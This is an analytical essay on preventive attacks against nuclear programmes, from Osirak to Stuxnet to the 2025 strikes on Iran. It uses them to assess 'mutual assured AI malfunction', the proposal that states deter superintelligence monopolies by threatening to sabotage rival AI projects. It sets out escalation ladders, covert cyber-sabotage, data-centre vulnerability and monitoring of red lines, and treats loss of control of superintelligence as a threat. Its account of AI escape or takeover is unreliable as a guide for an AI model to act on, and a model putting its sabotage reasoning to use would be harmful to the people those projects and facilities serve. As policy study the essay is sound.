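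Burr and Richelson conclude that attacking China's nuclear programme would have done far more harm than good, because China proved as cautious as Robert Johnson had expected. But the United States' decision not to attack depended on a belief that it could live with a nuclear-armed China. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to end its independence would not have the same reason to hold back.

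### Five attacks and the time they gained

Other governments did attack, usually because they thought the danger was greater or the target easier to destroy.

| Target | What the attackers feared | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy-water plant in occupied Norway, 1942–44 | A German atomic bomb | Commandos and bombers attacked the plant, and saboteurs sank a ferry that was carrying its heavy water to Germany. |
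| Osirak reactor, Iraq, June 1981 | An Iraqi bomb that could destroy Israel | Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor before it started up. |
| Al Kibar reactor, Syria, September 2007 | A secret source of plutonium, built with North Korean help | Israeli aircraft bombed the reactor before it started up. |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran, around 2009–10 | Enriched uranium for an Iranian bomb | Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, changed the speed of the plant's centrifuges. |
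| Several Iranian nuclear sites, June 2025 | A growing stock of uranium close to bomb grade | Israel bombed sites and killed scientists, and the United States then bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. |

**Norway.** The Allies had to attack repeatedly. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, the first British commando raid failed in 1942, and a bombing raid in November 1943 set production back by only a few months. The Allies could keep attacking because they were already at war with Germany and had nothing more to fear from German retaliation.

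**Iraq.** The 1981 raid on Osirak destroyed the reactor, but scholars dispute whether it delayed an Iraqi bomb. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* uses Iraqi sources to argue that the raid led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, which had not existed before, but also left it with a slower and more difficult technical route to a bomb. A decade later, despite the programme's great inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build one. If Iraq had no weapons programme in 1981, the raid could have delayed a bomb only by closing off a route that Iraq might have taken later.

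Sceptics add that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons. France had supplied it for civilian use, and international inspectors monitored it. If Iraq had made plutonium illegally, it would probably have lost its supply of fuel.

After Israel's raid, Saddam Hussein committed ten times as many scientists and ten times as much money to Iraq's main nuclear centre, according to Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*. It calls this an example of the political scientist Scott Silverstone's "preventive war paradox", in which a militarily successful attack makes the attacker less safe in the long run. Israel did not suffer the full effect, because Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 and lost the war that followed. American bombers missed some Iraqi nuclear sites in that war because nobody had told them the sites existed, but UN inspectors dismantled much of the programme afterwards.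 Israel was lucky, because if Saddam had stayed out of Kuwait, the raid might have led Iraq to build the bomb it was meant to prevent.

Iraq, already at war with Iran, did not retaliate directly. In 1991 it fired missiles at Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, but they landed far from it.

**Syria.** Israel's 2007 raid on a Syrian reactor is the clearest success. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to hide the evidence from inspectors, and there is little public sign that it built another reactor. Chellaney (2025), in *Israel’s preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear*, counts the raid as only a delay, but Syria had no bomb when its civil war began in 2011 and was in no position to resume afterwards. Syria did not retaliate, and few governments complained. Israel did not admit to the raid for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria to deny that it had lost anything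 worth fighting over.

President George W. Bush had refused an Israeli request that the United States bomb the reactor. He wrote that the Air Force could have destroyed it easily, but he expected a severe political reaction to an unannounced attack on a sovereign country. So a government may decline to attack even when it is confident of success.

The difference between Syria and Iraq probably has a lot to do with expertise. Syria had relied on North Korea and could not easily replace the reactor it lost, whereas Iraq had its own scientists, who could try another method. International Security's policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* likewise warns that attacks may temporarily halt a programme but may lead states with advanced nuclear capabilities to intensify their efforts. It adds that an attack can drive a programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

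The Stuxnet worm probably destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* concludes that the attack failed if it was meant to destroy every centrifuge, but may have succeeded for a while if the aim was to break a limited number without being noticed. The New York Times reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials estimated the attack had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by eighteen months to two years. That estimate looks too high, because Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

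Iran acknowledged that software had affected its centrifuges but did not respond with force. American officials later blamed Iran for cyberattacks on American banks and for a 2012 attack that disabled about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. Nobody has shown conclusively that these attacks were revenge for Stuxnet.

Lindsay argued in 2013 that cyber weapons slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones. Many people had taken Stuxnet as proof of the opposite, that weak states could now cripple strong ones cheaply and anonymously. Lindsay reasoned that turning software into a weapon that breaks machinery is complicated, which makes cyberattacks harder, and defence easier, than people tend to assume. He also concluded that cyber weapons are most attractive when deterrence works, because the attacker then wants to do damage without starting a war.

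**Iran since 2025.** Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later with bombs designed to reach deeply buried sites. President Trump said the attack had "obliterated" the main facilities. A leaked early assessment by American military intelligence estimated that it had delayed Iran's programme by a few months. In July the Pentagon raised the estimate to one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), thought Iran could start enriching uranium again within months.

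These estimates partly measure different things, since a country can restart a few centrifuges long before it can rebuild its enrichment industry. The largest uncertainty concerned the uranium Iran had already enriched. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent when the war began, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further, and inspectors lost track of it after the attacks.

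Iran responded with hundreds of missiles, which killed about thirty people in Israel, and with an attack on an American base in Qatar that it had signalled in advance. It also suspended cooperation with the inspectors. The fighting stopped after twelve days, but the United States and Israel attacked again at the end of February 2026, when the inspectors still could not verify where the uranium was. The delay needed renewing after eight months, which is a short time given the retaliation and the loss of cooperation with inspectors.

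Four days into the 2025 war, Chellaney argued that the war could make an Iranian bomb inevitable. Later attacks make this forecast hard to test, because they may have strengthened Iran's wish for a bomb while reducing its ability to build one.

### What makes an attack more likely

These famous cases could mislead readers about how often threatened states attack. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck, or seriously considered striking, another state's nuclear facilities. Fuhrmann's separate survey, which continues past 2000, lists more than a dozen times that states targeted facilities in countries without nuclear weapons. Nearly all of the attacks took place during wars that had started for other reasons, and only a handful, including those on Osirak and Al Kibar, came in peacetime.

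Governments considered many more attacks. Indira Gandhi approved plans to strike Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s, but India called off the raid at the last minute. Egypt planned to destroy Dimona in 1967. The Soviet Union asked for American help against a South African plant in the 1970s and did not get it. In 1994 the United States was prepared to risk war over North Korea's programme, according to William Perry, its defence secretary at the time. A diplomatic agreement then ended the crisis temporarily.

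In the statistical analysis, a state was more likely to attack another's nuclear programme, or seriously consider it, if the two had fought before, if the state with the programme was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policy interests were very different. The estimated effect of past violence was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the effect is probably real but could be small or very large. Other researchers reproduced the estimate in 2020 with the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but not that the pattern would hold for new cases.

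An earlier version of the study, by Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), reports that neither retaliation nor international condemnation deterred attackers. This is hard to reconcile with individual cases. The United States held back from attacking China and North Korea partly because of the military costs, and India feared condemnation. There are so few peacetime attacks to study that the statistics could easily miss an effect that mattered in particular decisions. Both findings are also consistent with governments accepting high costs only when they think their survival is at stake.

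On these results, China has some of the reasons that led other states to attack weapons programmes. It fought the United States in Korea, and the two countries' interests differ widely. But the United States is a democracy, and Fuhrmann finds that every attack on a state without nuclear weapons had a non-democratic target. This may be because democracies (the United States, Britain and Israel) carried out many of the strikes, and they were more willing to trust another democracy with the bomb. Chinese leaders might not trust an American government with superintelligence.

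### Attacks on data centres

The first well-documented military attacks on large commercial data centres came in March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel. Amazon's cloud business said that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. The drones damaged buildings and cut power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage.

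Amazon divides its Emirati data centres into three zones so customers can switch to another if one fails. The attack disrupted two of the three at once, and many customers lost access to their applications. Amazon advised customers to back up their data and move their work to other regions, and warned that repairs would take time.

The attack showed that fairly cheap weapons can disable a modern data centre, and that backup systems designed for accidents may fail when an enemy chooses the targets. But customers who had copies of their data could carry on elsewhere. A company in the middle of training a frontier model would need a comparable number of spare chips to continue elsewhere, which is much harder to arrange than moving a website.

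Iran also had advantages that China would lack in an attack on American AI. The Emirates and Bahrain lie across the Gulf from Iran, while the Colossus 2 data centre is in Tennessee, more than 10,000 kilometres from Beijing. Iran was already at war, so it did not have to decide whether destroying a data centre was worth starting a war. The strikes are therefore better evidence of how vulnerable data centres are than of whether a rival would attack them in peacetime.

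### How far these cases apply to AI

The biggest difference between these cases and an attack on American AI is the strength of the target. The states that attacked nuclear programmes in peacetime were stronger than their targets, which had no nuclear weapons. China would be attacking a country that is militarily stronger than it is and has thousands of nuclear warheads.

States have sometimes considered attacking nuclear-armed opponents. Some Americans called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union threatened China's nuclear facilities during border fighting in 1969, though historians are unsure whether it meant to act. Neither attack took place. In June 2025 Ukraine, the weaker state in its war with Russia, used drones smuggled into the country to destroy bombers capable of carrying nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but the two had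 already been at war for more than three years. Nothing in this history closely resembles an open, peacetime attack on a stronger nuclear power. Covert sabotage like Stuxnet seems a more realistic choice for China, and Lindsay's conclusions suggest why it would be both attractive and difficult.

A rival's fear could also be greater than in most of these cases. After the Osirak raid, Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Iraqi bombs would have meant "another Holocaust". Robert Johnson thought that a Chinese bomb would be tolerable. The two men reached opposite conclusions about what a hostile state would do with the bomb, even though the weapon's effects were well known. Chinese leaders would have to judge both American intentions and a much less familiar technology. The Israeli example is a better guide to their behaviour if they come to see American superintelligence as a threat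 to their survival, and the American one if they don't.

The delays are harder to compare. A setback of one or two years looks disappointing for a nuclear programme, because the bomb is about as dangerous when it arrives late, but in AI it would exceed the current American lead. Even Stuxnet's disputed results would be a major success by this standard. However, the leader in AI has more money and expertise than any other country, so it would probably respond more like Iraq than like Syria. It might move its project into secrecy and put far more resources into it.

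Delay also helped some attackers because other events intervened. Iraq invaded Kuwait nine years after the Osirak raid, and Syria's civil war began less than four years after the raid on Al Kibar. *The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, argues for patience because nuclear programmes take years, during which a hostile government may fall or other powers may persuade it to give up its programme, as happened in Libya. Both arguments depend on having years in which something else can change. In a fast takeoff, a rival could not count on such changes, whether it attacked or waited.

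## The proposal for mutual assured AI malfunction

Most attacks on nuclear programmes did no more than delay them. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the threat of attack could achieve more in AI. They argue that if every state expected its rivals to sabotage a bid for dominance, no state would make one, and nobody would have to carry out the sabotage. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

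Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was running the AI data company Scale AI when the three published the proposal in March 2025. They revised it that April. Their strategy also aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to use AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces, but MAIM is the part meant to stop one state from dominating.

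### The argument

The argument has three premises, from which the authors draw two conclusions.

1. A state that built superintelligence and kept control of it would threaten other states' survival.
2. A state that built superintelligence and lost control of it would also threaten their survival.
3. Other states can sabotage AI projects fairly easily.
4. Other states will therefore disable any project that seems likely to give its owner a monopoly on superintelligence.
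5. States will foresee this, so they will not attempt such a monopoly.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the first premise in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They put less weight on any particular superweapon than on speed, arguing that a state with far better AI could keep developing and deploying new weapons faster than anyone else. They also think promises would be useless, since a US pledge to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

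In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether one state could get that far ahead, because the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. The first premise therefore requires either a fast takeoff or governments that fear one. It also requires that superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence, which Fearon doubts, or that governments believe it could.

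The second premise gives rivals a reason to act even if they trust the leader's intentions. Suppose a rival sees a 30 percent chance that the leader will lose control of its superintelligence and, if the leader keeps control, a 50 percent chance that it will use the AI against the rival. The rival's total risk is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 65 percent. Proof that the leader's intentions were peaceful would lower the risk only to 30 percent, and proof that it would keep control would lower it only to 50 percent.

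Loss of control would endanger the leader's allies too, so Hendrycks and Khoja expect them to be gravely concerned about a recursion. That would give countries such as Japan and Germany, which have mostly sided with the United States so far, a reason to resist it. But the risk of losing control will motivate only governments that take it seriously, and few have acted as if they do.

Hendrycks and Khoja give several reasons for thinking that sabotage is easy. Frontier data centres contain billions of dollars' worth of hardware and are hard to build underground because they give off so much heat. Most AI companies have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that the leader needs to stay ahead. These reasons describe AI development in 2025, and the third premise could become false if data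 centres or security changed. Sabotage also has to be easy enough that rivals can stop a determined leader repeatedly, which is harder than damaging its project once.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusions depend on further assumptions. The fourth step assumes that a threatened state will attack if it can, but the United States could have attacked China's nuclear programme in 1964 and chose not to. The fifth assumes that the leading state believes its rivals will act and would rather give up its project than risk losing it.

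### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues describe five levels of action, from the least to the most severe.

1. Espionage: a state secretly learns what its rival is building and how far the project has got.
2. Covert sabotage: it damages the project without revealing that it did so, much as Stuxnet damaged Iran's centrifuges.
3. Overt cyberattack: it disrupts the project in a way that the victim is bound to notice.
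4. Physical attack: it uses military force against data centres.
5. Wider hostilities: it threatens or attacks things that have nothing to do with AI.

They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary because they expect the lower levels to be enough. Barnett and Scher describe a similar ladder, with attacks on chip supply chains near the top. They point out that states might climb it by carrying out one kind of sabotage after another, or might police themselves in response to the threat alone.

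Attacks at the lower levels are safer for the attacker but show its determination less clearly. A developer whose training run goes badly may blame its own engineers, in which case covert sabotage delays the project without revealing the rival's determination. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a developer doesn't need to know who attacked it, because the general risk of sabotage can discourage a project. This is true as long as the developer suspects sabotage. An overt cyberattack avoids this problem, but the victim's government then has to decide in public how to respond.

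The ladder also becomes more dangerous if its lower levels stop working. *Against racing to AGI* warns that AI might improve surveillance enough to make covert sabotage infeasible. If AI projects also became very resistant to cyberattacks, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable.

### Why the authors call MAIM the default

The idea of attacking data centres to stop superintelligence is older than MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* describes this proposal as a precursor. Yudkowsky wanted force to back an agreement, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues think states can deter each other without one. In their view, states already have the motive and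 the means to do so, and only have to recognise this.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that governments can begin without a special decision about superintelligence, because intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and military cyber units already prepare to disrupt it. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts understand AI's strategic importance as well as American analysts do.

The proposal's supporters have given different accounts of whether MAIM is already in place. The paper says that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. In a TIME article published the same week, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt wrote that they expected it to "become the default regime" as countries recognised the possibility. Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja called the default "unstructured preemption" and wrote that the MAIM proposals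 would turn it into something more stable.

These statements are compatible if the two sides are mutually vulnerable today. Each side can probably damage the other's projects, but it's much less clear that either government believes the other would do so or has changed its plans as a result. Barnett and Scher say more cautiously that a regime of this kind "may be a default".

A reader of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* passed on a puzzle from the writer Robert Wright. If the argument is right, a rational adversary should already be sabotaging American AI, yet none seemed to be. The reader suggested that adversaries might expect to gain more from spying on American projects than from stopping them, might think superintelligence is still far away, or might be carrying out sabotage that nobody has noticed. The first two explanations would mean that mutual assured AI malfunction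 is not yet the default.

### Why they reject a crash programme

A government crash programme is the clearest example of the bid for monopoly that MAIM is supposed to deter. Hendrycks and colleagues describe what could happen if the United States started a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Rivals might disable the project, or the United States might lose control of the AI. Even if it avoided both, it might fail to produce superintelligence or a decisive weapon. China would still have seen the project as an attempt to dominate it, so the United States would have made China more hostile and gained little power. Hendrycks and colleagues consider severe escalation the typical result.

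Secrecy would probably not solve this problem. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* notes that foreign governments could notice the project's electricity use and the movements of well-known researchers. The original Manhattan Project leaked to foreign spies despite wartime secrecy, even though it had no giant data centres to hide. The article also suggests that China might try a limited conventional attack, or even a small nuclear one, hoping to stop the project without provoking full nuclear retaliation.

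Hendrycks and Khoja go further and argue that pursuing total dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war. On this view, a rival that threatens sabotage is defending itself. They concede that most people don't yet see it that way, but expect norms to change as security officials understand the danger better.

The proposal calls for the United States to keep competing by making more of its own chips and using AI in its armed forces, and the TIME article describes MAIM as a way to "maintain strategic advantage". The strategy therefore requires rivals to tolerate an American lead but not a monopoly. Hendrycks and Khoja draw the line at an intelligence recursion. Critics doubt that rivals could see when a project had crossed that line, an argument made in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*.

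### Measures to keep the standoff stable

Without safeguards, mutual vulnerability could lead to war by mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues propose several measures to prevent this, most of which have Cold War precedents.

The first is to make the steps of escalation known in advance. If both governments understand that a cyberattack on a training run is a limited response to that project, the victim is less likely to mistake it for the start of a general war. Each side also has to know that the other is prepared to sabotage its projects, because a threat it doesn't know about can't deter it.

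They also recommend building large AI data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with many of their missile silos. A physical attack would then kill fewer people, and the victim's government would face less pressure to retaliate against the attacker's population. But an attack that kills fewer people is also easier to order, so remote data centres, like known escalation steps, could make the threat of attack more believable and an actual attack more tempting.

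Rivals will also need to tell threatening projects apart from ordinary AI services, or a frightened government might attack both. If the leader separated the two and let others verify the separation, rivals could leave the ordinary services alone. This would spare the economy much damage, but it would also show rivals exactly where to attack.

Inspections would let states rely less on spying to confirm what a data centre was doing. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares this to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to observe military forces. Because data centres contain commercial and military secrets, the paper suggests that AI systems might do the inspecting. An AI inspector could examine the code and activity at a site and report only whether the site complied with the rules. Both sides would have to trust the inspector, and the paper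 calls the idea speculative.

Hendrycks and Khoja believe the threat of sabotage would lead states to accept inspections. Governments are unlikely to open their data centres without a strong reason, and a wary government won't accept a voluntary halt that it can't check. A state that expects rivals to sabotage its projects if they remain suspicious has a reason to let them inspect its data centres. Inspections could eventually supplement spying and sabotage as the basis of deterrence and help enforce agreements with stricter limits, but states would still threaten to disable projects that broke those agreements.

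The most unusual measure is an agreement not to fortify AI projects against attack. It follows the example of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other. If the leading state fortified its AI projects, its rivals would lose their means of stopping it, so they might attack before the fortifications were finished.

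This measure is hard to combine with the strategy's aim of keeping AI away from terrorists. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, developers should protect model weights like classified intelligence for this purpose. Barnett and Scher warned that the same precautions could also shut out rival governments. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) reject the goal of vulnerability altogether. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they want to deter conflict by making AI systems more resilient.

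### How MAIM differs from MAD

The name invites a comparison with mutual assured destruction (MAD), but the two work differently.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What provokes a response | A nuclear attack | A project that could give one state dominance |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What the response does | Destroys much of the attacker's country | Disables the project |
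| What each side must keep | Weapons that can survive a first strike | The ability to see and disable the other's projects |
| What each side leaves exposed | Its cities | Its AI projects |

Strategists distinguish deterrence by punishment, which threatens to hurt an attacker, from deterrence by denial, which threatens to make an action fail. MAD relies on punishment, while the lower levels of MAIM rely mainly on denial. Denial has to be very reliable if the prize is large. Suppose a superintelligence project costs 5 and success is worth 100. If sabotage works 90 percent of the time and destroys only the project, trying is still worth 0.1 × 100 − 5, or 5, on average. The leading state would give up only if sabotage worked more than 95 percent of the time.

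Adding punishment considerably lowers the success rate needed for deterrence. If the leader lost another 50 when sabotage succeeded, perhaps through wider hostilities, a success rate above about 63 percent would be enough to deter it. But attacks that would add so large a loss are also the most likely to bring retaliation against the saboteur.

Mazarr argues that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of MAD. He says the Cold War was stable because both sides had a secure second strike and neither could gain by attacking first, whereas MAIM makes a doctrine of constantly threatening first strikes. The difference would matter most in a crisis. A nuclear power that received an ambiguous warning could usually wait, because it could still retaliate if the warning proved true, but a state that relied on MAIM might lose its only chance to act by waiting.

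Hendrycks and Khoja answered similar comparisons in September 2025, before Mazarr wrote this. They say that the parallel with MAD was only "pedagogical", and that the argument rests on features of AI itself. In their view, critics are wrong to judge MAIM by whether retaliation would be reliable, because MAIM does not depend on retaliation. They add that MAD has lasted even though reality has often strained its assumptions. Their aim for MAIM is also more modest. They want it to hold off dangerous projects for some years, until states can move to a form of deterrence that is easier to verify.

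This reply is fair as far as the premises go, since none mentions nuclear weapons, but it removes a good reason to expect MAIM to be stable. The TIME article pointed out that MAD had prevented catastrophic conflict for decades, and predicted a "parallel deterrence dynamic" for AI. If the parallel is only a teaching aid, the nuclear peace is not evidence that MAIM would keep the peace too.

Hendrycks and Khoja prefer to compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but that comparison is less encouraging. The threat of attack did not stop Iran from enriching uranium, and its rivals resorted to sabotage and then war, both of which MAIM is meant to make unnecessary.

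### Prediction, deterrence and recommendation

Supporters and critics of MAIM often argue about different things because the term covers three separate claims. The first is a prediction that states will sabotage a rival that seems close to dominating them. The second is that deterrence will work because leaders will expect this sabotage and hold back. The third is a recommendation that governments prepare and announce the threat, and adopt the measures that are supposed to keep it stable.

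The prediction could be true even if the deterrence claim is false. A leader might doubt its rivals' determination, or think the potential gain worth the risk, and continue until the rivals attacked. An attack would confirm the prediction and show that deterrence had failed in that case. A long period without attacks would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that the threat was working or that nobody was trying to build superintelligence alone.

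The recommendation does not follow automatically from either claim. Clear escalation steps and inspections could prevent mistakes between states that will threaten each other anyway, even if the threats never deter anyone. But announcing a threat could be unwise even if it would usually deter, because it might convince a rival that war was coming. Mazarr prefers the opposite policy, in which the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects.

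Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they advocate attacks on AI projects. They could still recommend threatening such attacks, since governments have long threatened nuclear retaliation they hoped never to carry out. But some of the group's other statements are plainly advice. The TIME article says that the United States must make clear that destabilising projects will provoke "retaliation", and should expand its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, its political arm, called on policymakers to implement the strategy.

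Other readers have interpreted the same paper differently. *Against racing to AGI* treats MAIM mainly as a regime that states would adopt out of self-interest, and notes that mutual deterrence would slow a state's own AI as well as its rival's. MIRI reads MAIM as a proposal to limit AI at home and coerce other countries into doing the same. The TIME article discusses stopping Beijing much more than accepting limits on American projects, although deterrence would not be mutual without those limits.

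Hendrycks and Khoja use the distinction to argue that many complaints about MAIM are really complaints about racing to superintelligence. They say poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could lead states to attack too early whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM. This answers critics who blame the proposal for dangers it only predicts, but not those who think an official threat would make the dangers worse, since they are objecting to the recommendation.

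Either the prediction or the deterrence claim could be enough to support the ceiling claim. Rivals prevent dominance if they successfully sabotage every serious attempt or if the expectation of sabotage stops anyone from trying. Hendrycks and Khoja believe the threat would in practice deter a bid for dominance, but that MAIM would be useful even against a leader determined to continue. The leader would have to divert resources from research to protection, and might choose less dangerous methods to avoid the worst attacks. Its rivals would also have clearer evidence of its intentions. If MAIM only slowed the leader and warned its rivals, they would still need another way to stop it.

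## Whether the threat of sabotage would work

MAIM will restrain a leader only if the leader expects its rivals to notice a bid for dominance and stop it. In April 2025 David Abecassis of MIRI listed the conditions such a threat has to meet, drawing partly on Mazarr's earlier research on deterrence. There must be a red line that the leader has to cross on its way to dominance. Rivals must be able to explain where the line is and see when the leader crosses it. The leader must believe that rivals are able and willing to respond, and that the harm from their response would outweigh anything it could gain. Its government must also weigh harms and benefits, though it need not be perfectly rational. Abecassis thinks MAIM falls short on several of these conditions, most seriously on red lines.

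Wildeford and Oscar Delaney made a similar list of seven features that explain why nuclear deterrence worked. They think MAIM clearly lacks four of them: an obvious red line, a visible attack, an identifiable attacker and a shared understanding of the standoff. They are unsure about the other three, including whether sabotage would succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation or on knowing who attacked. This answers part of the list, but not the concerns about red lines and visibility, because a rival needs both to stop a project in advance.

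### Seeing how close the leader is

Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers in August 2025 that governments could easily misjudge a rival's progress by counting chips and data centres, because better algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning from less data may matter just as much. His example is DeepSeek's R1, which needed much less money and infrastructure than comparable American models. It surprised senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations, although the United States had probably been following Chinese AI for about a decade.

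Arnold also expects progress to come in spurts, perhaps too quickly for intelligence agencies to keep up. At least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, some at several sites. A spy who can tell how close a project is to superintelligence can probably also steal its secrets. The leading state therefore has good reason to block even spying that would reassure its rivals, or to spread false information that makes its AI look less advanced.

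A rival could miss a real bid for dominance, or it could attack a harmless project, such as a stockpile of chips for a national cloud service. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the leader is making a bid, and the rival's analysts would raise the alarm in 90 percent of real cases but also in 20 percent of harmless ones. Only a third of their alarms would be correct. If they demanded stronger evidence, they might raise the alarm in 60 percent of real cases and 5 percent of harmless ones. Then 57 percent of their alarms would be correct, but they would miss 40 percent of real bids.

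Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres in March 2026 suggest how little an attacker may know about its targets. According to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, Iran very probably did not know whether American or Israeli forces used the sites. Cloud companies do not publish lists of their customers or say where each customer's work runs. Iran's Revolutionary Guard told state media that it had attacked the sites to find out what role they played in supporting enemy forces.

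Hendrycks and Khoja answer that inspections would give rivals a better view of the leader's progress, and that the threat of sabotage would persuade the leader to accept them. Abecassis calls this circular. A threat to respond when the leader crosses a red line is weak if nobody can tell when that happens, but rivals would need the threat to get the inspections that let them tell. They could avoid this problem by threatening things they can already see, such as ordinary data centres, though that would look more like blackmail than self-defence. The argument is not completely circular, because a rival with a rough idea of the leader's progress can make a partly believable threat, which it might use to win limited inspections and then ask for more.

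While the United States leads, China has the greater need to monitor its rival's progress, and it would also find this easier than the United States would. Arnold describes security at American laboratories as shockingly lax and notes that open societies are easier to spy on. Chinese laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate, although the models that Chinese companies publish reveal something about their progress.

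But China could know exactly what American laboratories are doing and still not know what their work will lead to. Delaney, who reviewed the debate for IAPS in December 2025, points out that predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is much harder than tracking its development. He also reports that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that large language models, the basis of today's leading AI, will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, American superintelligence could surprise China even if Chinese spies had reported every step.

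### Where a red line could go

Hendrycks and colleagues propose an intelligence recursion as the red line. Hendrycks has described it as thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He expects that rivals could detect and disrupt it because it would probably take months.

Abecassis thinks this line comes too late. The same AI that writes ordinary software could also do AI research, so a leader might move from acceptable work to a recursion with little warning. The change could also be too gradual for anyone to say when it happened. Suppose AI systems do 30 percent of a laboratory's research, and their share rises by two percentage points a month. They would be doing all of it after just under three years, but no month would look very different from the one before. Strategists call such gradual advances "salami slicing".

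Rivals could set the limit earlier, at models capable of automating research, but it would be hard to tell which models cross it. Frontier models tend to improve at many things at once, so a company that wants a better programming assistant may also produce a better AI researcher. Developers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it, and they can add to its abilities afterwards with further training or with software that lets it use tools. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance, and a limit broad enough to cover every dangerous model would also cover many commercial ones.

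Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion is a specific enough line, and that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems to want to test the threshold. Laws that require "reasonable" behaviour also influence people without listing everything that is unreasonable. Governments could make the lines clearer through regular talks, and if those failed, a rival could use a small act of sabotage to show the leader that it had gone too far.

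Delaney's IAPS review gives a similar example. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably behave more aggressively if it knew that nobody would shoot. Vagueness can even help, because a state that doesn't know where the line is can't safely go right up to it.

These examples show that a vague line can deter, but they all concern actions the other side can observe. A government notices when its power grid fails or a foreign jet enters its airspace, even if it has not decided how to respond. It might not notice a recursion on a company's servers. Deterrence can probably survive vague red lines or poor visibility, but it would be much weaker with both, because the leader would not know what would provoke an attack and its rivals would not know whether the leader had done it. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that vagueness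 has limits, and say a threat to respond to "AGI" would be too vague to shape a rival's expectations.

Abecassis prefers an earlier red line that is easier to monitor, such as limits on making advanced chips or on gathering them in large data centres. Such limits would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI and require a rival to threaten force over what is now ordinary business.

### What a leader could protect

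The largest AI projects are becoming easier to find. A June 2026 article from the Modern War Institute lists American plans for an 11-gigawatt site in Texas and a 7.2-gigawatt site in Montana that covers thirteen thousand acres. It describes such campuses as national strategic assets that will need defending. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* points out that data centres, unlike data, can't be moved, and that the companies that own them have no air defences.

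A leader could spread a project over many sites. Suppose a rival has an 80 percent chance of disabling any site it attacks, and so an 80 percent chance of completely stopping a project with only one site. If the project has ten equal sites, and the attacks succeed or fail independently, the chance of disabling them all is about 11 percent. The leader still loses 80 percent of its computing power on average, so dispersal protects it much better against total loss than against heavy loss.

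Wildeford and Delaney think improvements in distributed computing could make AI development less dependent on particular places. For now, connections between distant sites are slower than those inside one building, so a leader might keep its most important training runs at a few large sites and use smaller sites for experiments and for running finished models.

Building underground would better protect a project from physical attack and make it harder to observe, but Hendrycks and Khoja argue that it would make the leader less competitive.

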